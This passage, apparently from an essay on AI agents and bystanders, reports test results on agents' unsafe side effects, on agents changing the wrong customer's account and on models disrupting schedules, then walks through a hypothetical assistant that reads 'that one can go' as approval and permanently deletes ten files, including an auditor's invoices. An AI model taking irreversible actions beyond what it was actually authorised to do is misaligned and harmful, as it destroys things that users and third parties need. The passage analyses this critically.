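Most of this evidence concerns the user who made the request. In the safety test by Jia and colleagues, the side-effects category comes closest to measuring harm to bystanders. The judge rated 65% of runs in this category unsafe on average, compared with 43% for misread intent. But the category also includes damage to resources and to the agent's environment, so it does not show how often another person lost something they needed. The agents that changed the wrong customer's account in the simulated shop provide more direct evidence, although from a narrower setting.

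Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested whether models can take several people's situations into account at once. In one task, five people with existing commitments had to fit in five meetings. Some of them then learned that a commitment could not be moved, while others might not hear. The model had to work out what each person believed about the calendars and plan the meetings from one person's point of view. It failed if its plan broke a constraint or disrupted existing commitments more than necessary.

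In the cases where Yin and colleagues could compare belief inference with planning, Claude Opus 5.5 got everyone's beliefs right every time but found an optimal plan only 67.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro found one in every case in the main comparison, so the task was not too hard for current models. The test covered only people who took part in the scheduling, not bystanders, and the model inferred their beliefs rather than their goals. The result still shows that an agent can understand other people correctly and then disrupt their plans more than it has to.

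A misread request could harm a third person. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find old files on a shared drive, and the assistant lists ten. One contains invoices that an auditor will need next month, but neither the manager nor the assistant knows about the audit. The manager looks at the first file, which doesn't contain the invoices, and replies, "Yes, that one can go." The assistant takes this as approval to delete the whole list and permanently deletes all ten files, including the invoices.

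The agent first misjudged what the manager wanted. Suppose it started out thinking the manager was equally likely to want all ten files deleted or to want to decide file by file. If it counts any "yes" as agreement, it might expect a yes 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, which raises the probability of "delete all" from 50% to 75%. But the manager said "that one". Someone who wanted every file gone might put it that way 10% of the time, and someone deciding file by file 60% of the time. Using these figures instead, the probability of "delete all" falls from 50% to 14%.

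The assistant could have corrected this mistake by asking, "Do you want me to delete all ten?" But a manager who has never heard of the audit might well say yes. The assistant would then be right about what the manager wanted, but the auditor would still lose the invoices.

Suppose each file has a 2% chance of being needed by someone outside the conversation, losing a needed file does that person 100 units of harm, and the extra work of archiving all ten files instead of deleting them counts as 1 unit of harm. Deleting them does 20 units of expected harm, so the assistant should archive them even after the manager has approved the whole list. Deletion would be better only if the chance for each file were below 0.1%. An assistant that considers only the manager's goals never makes this comparison, because it doesn't consider the auditor's need for the invoices.
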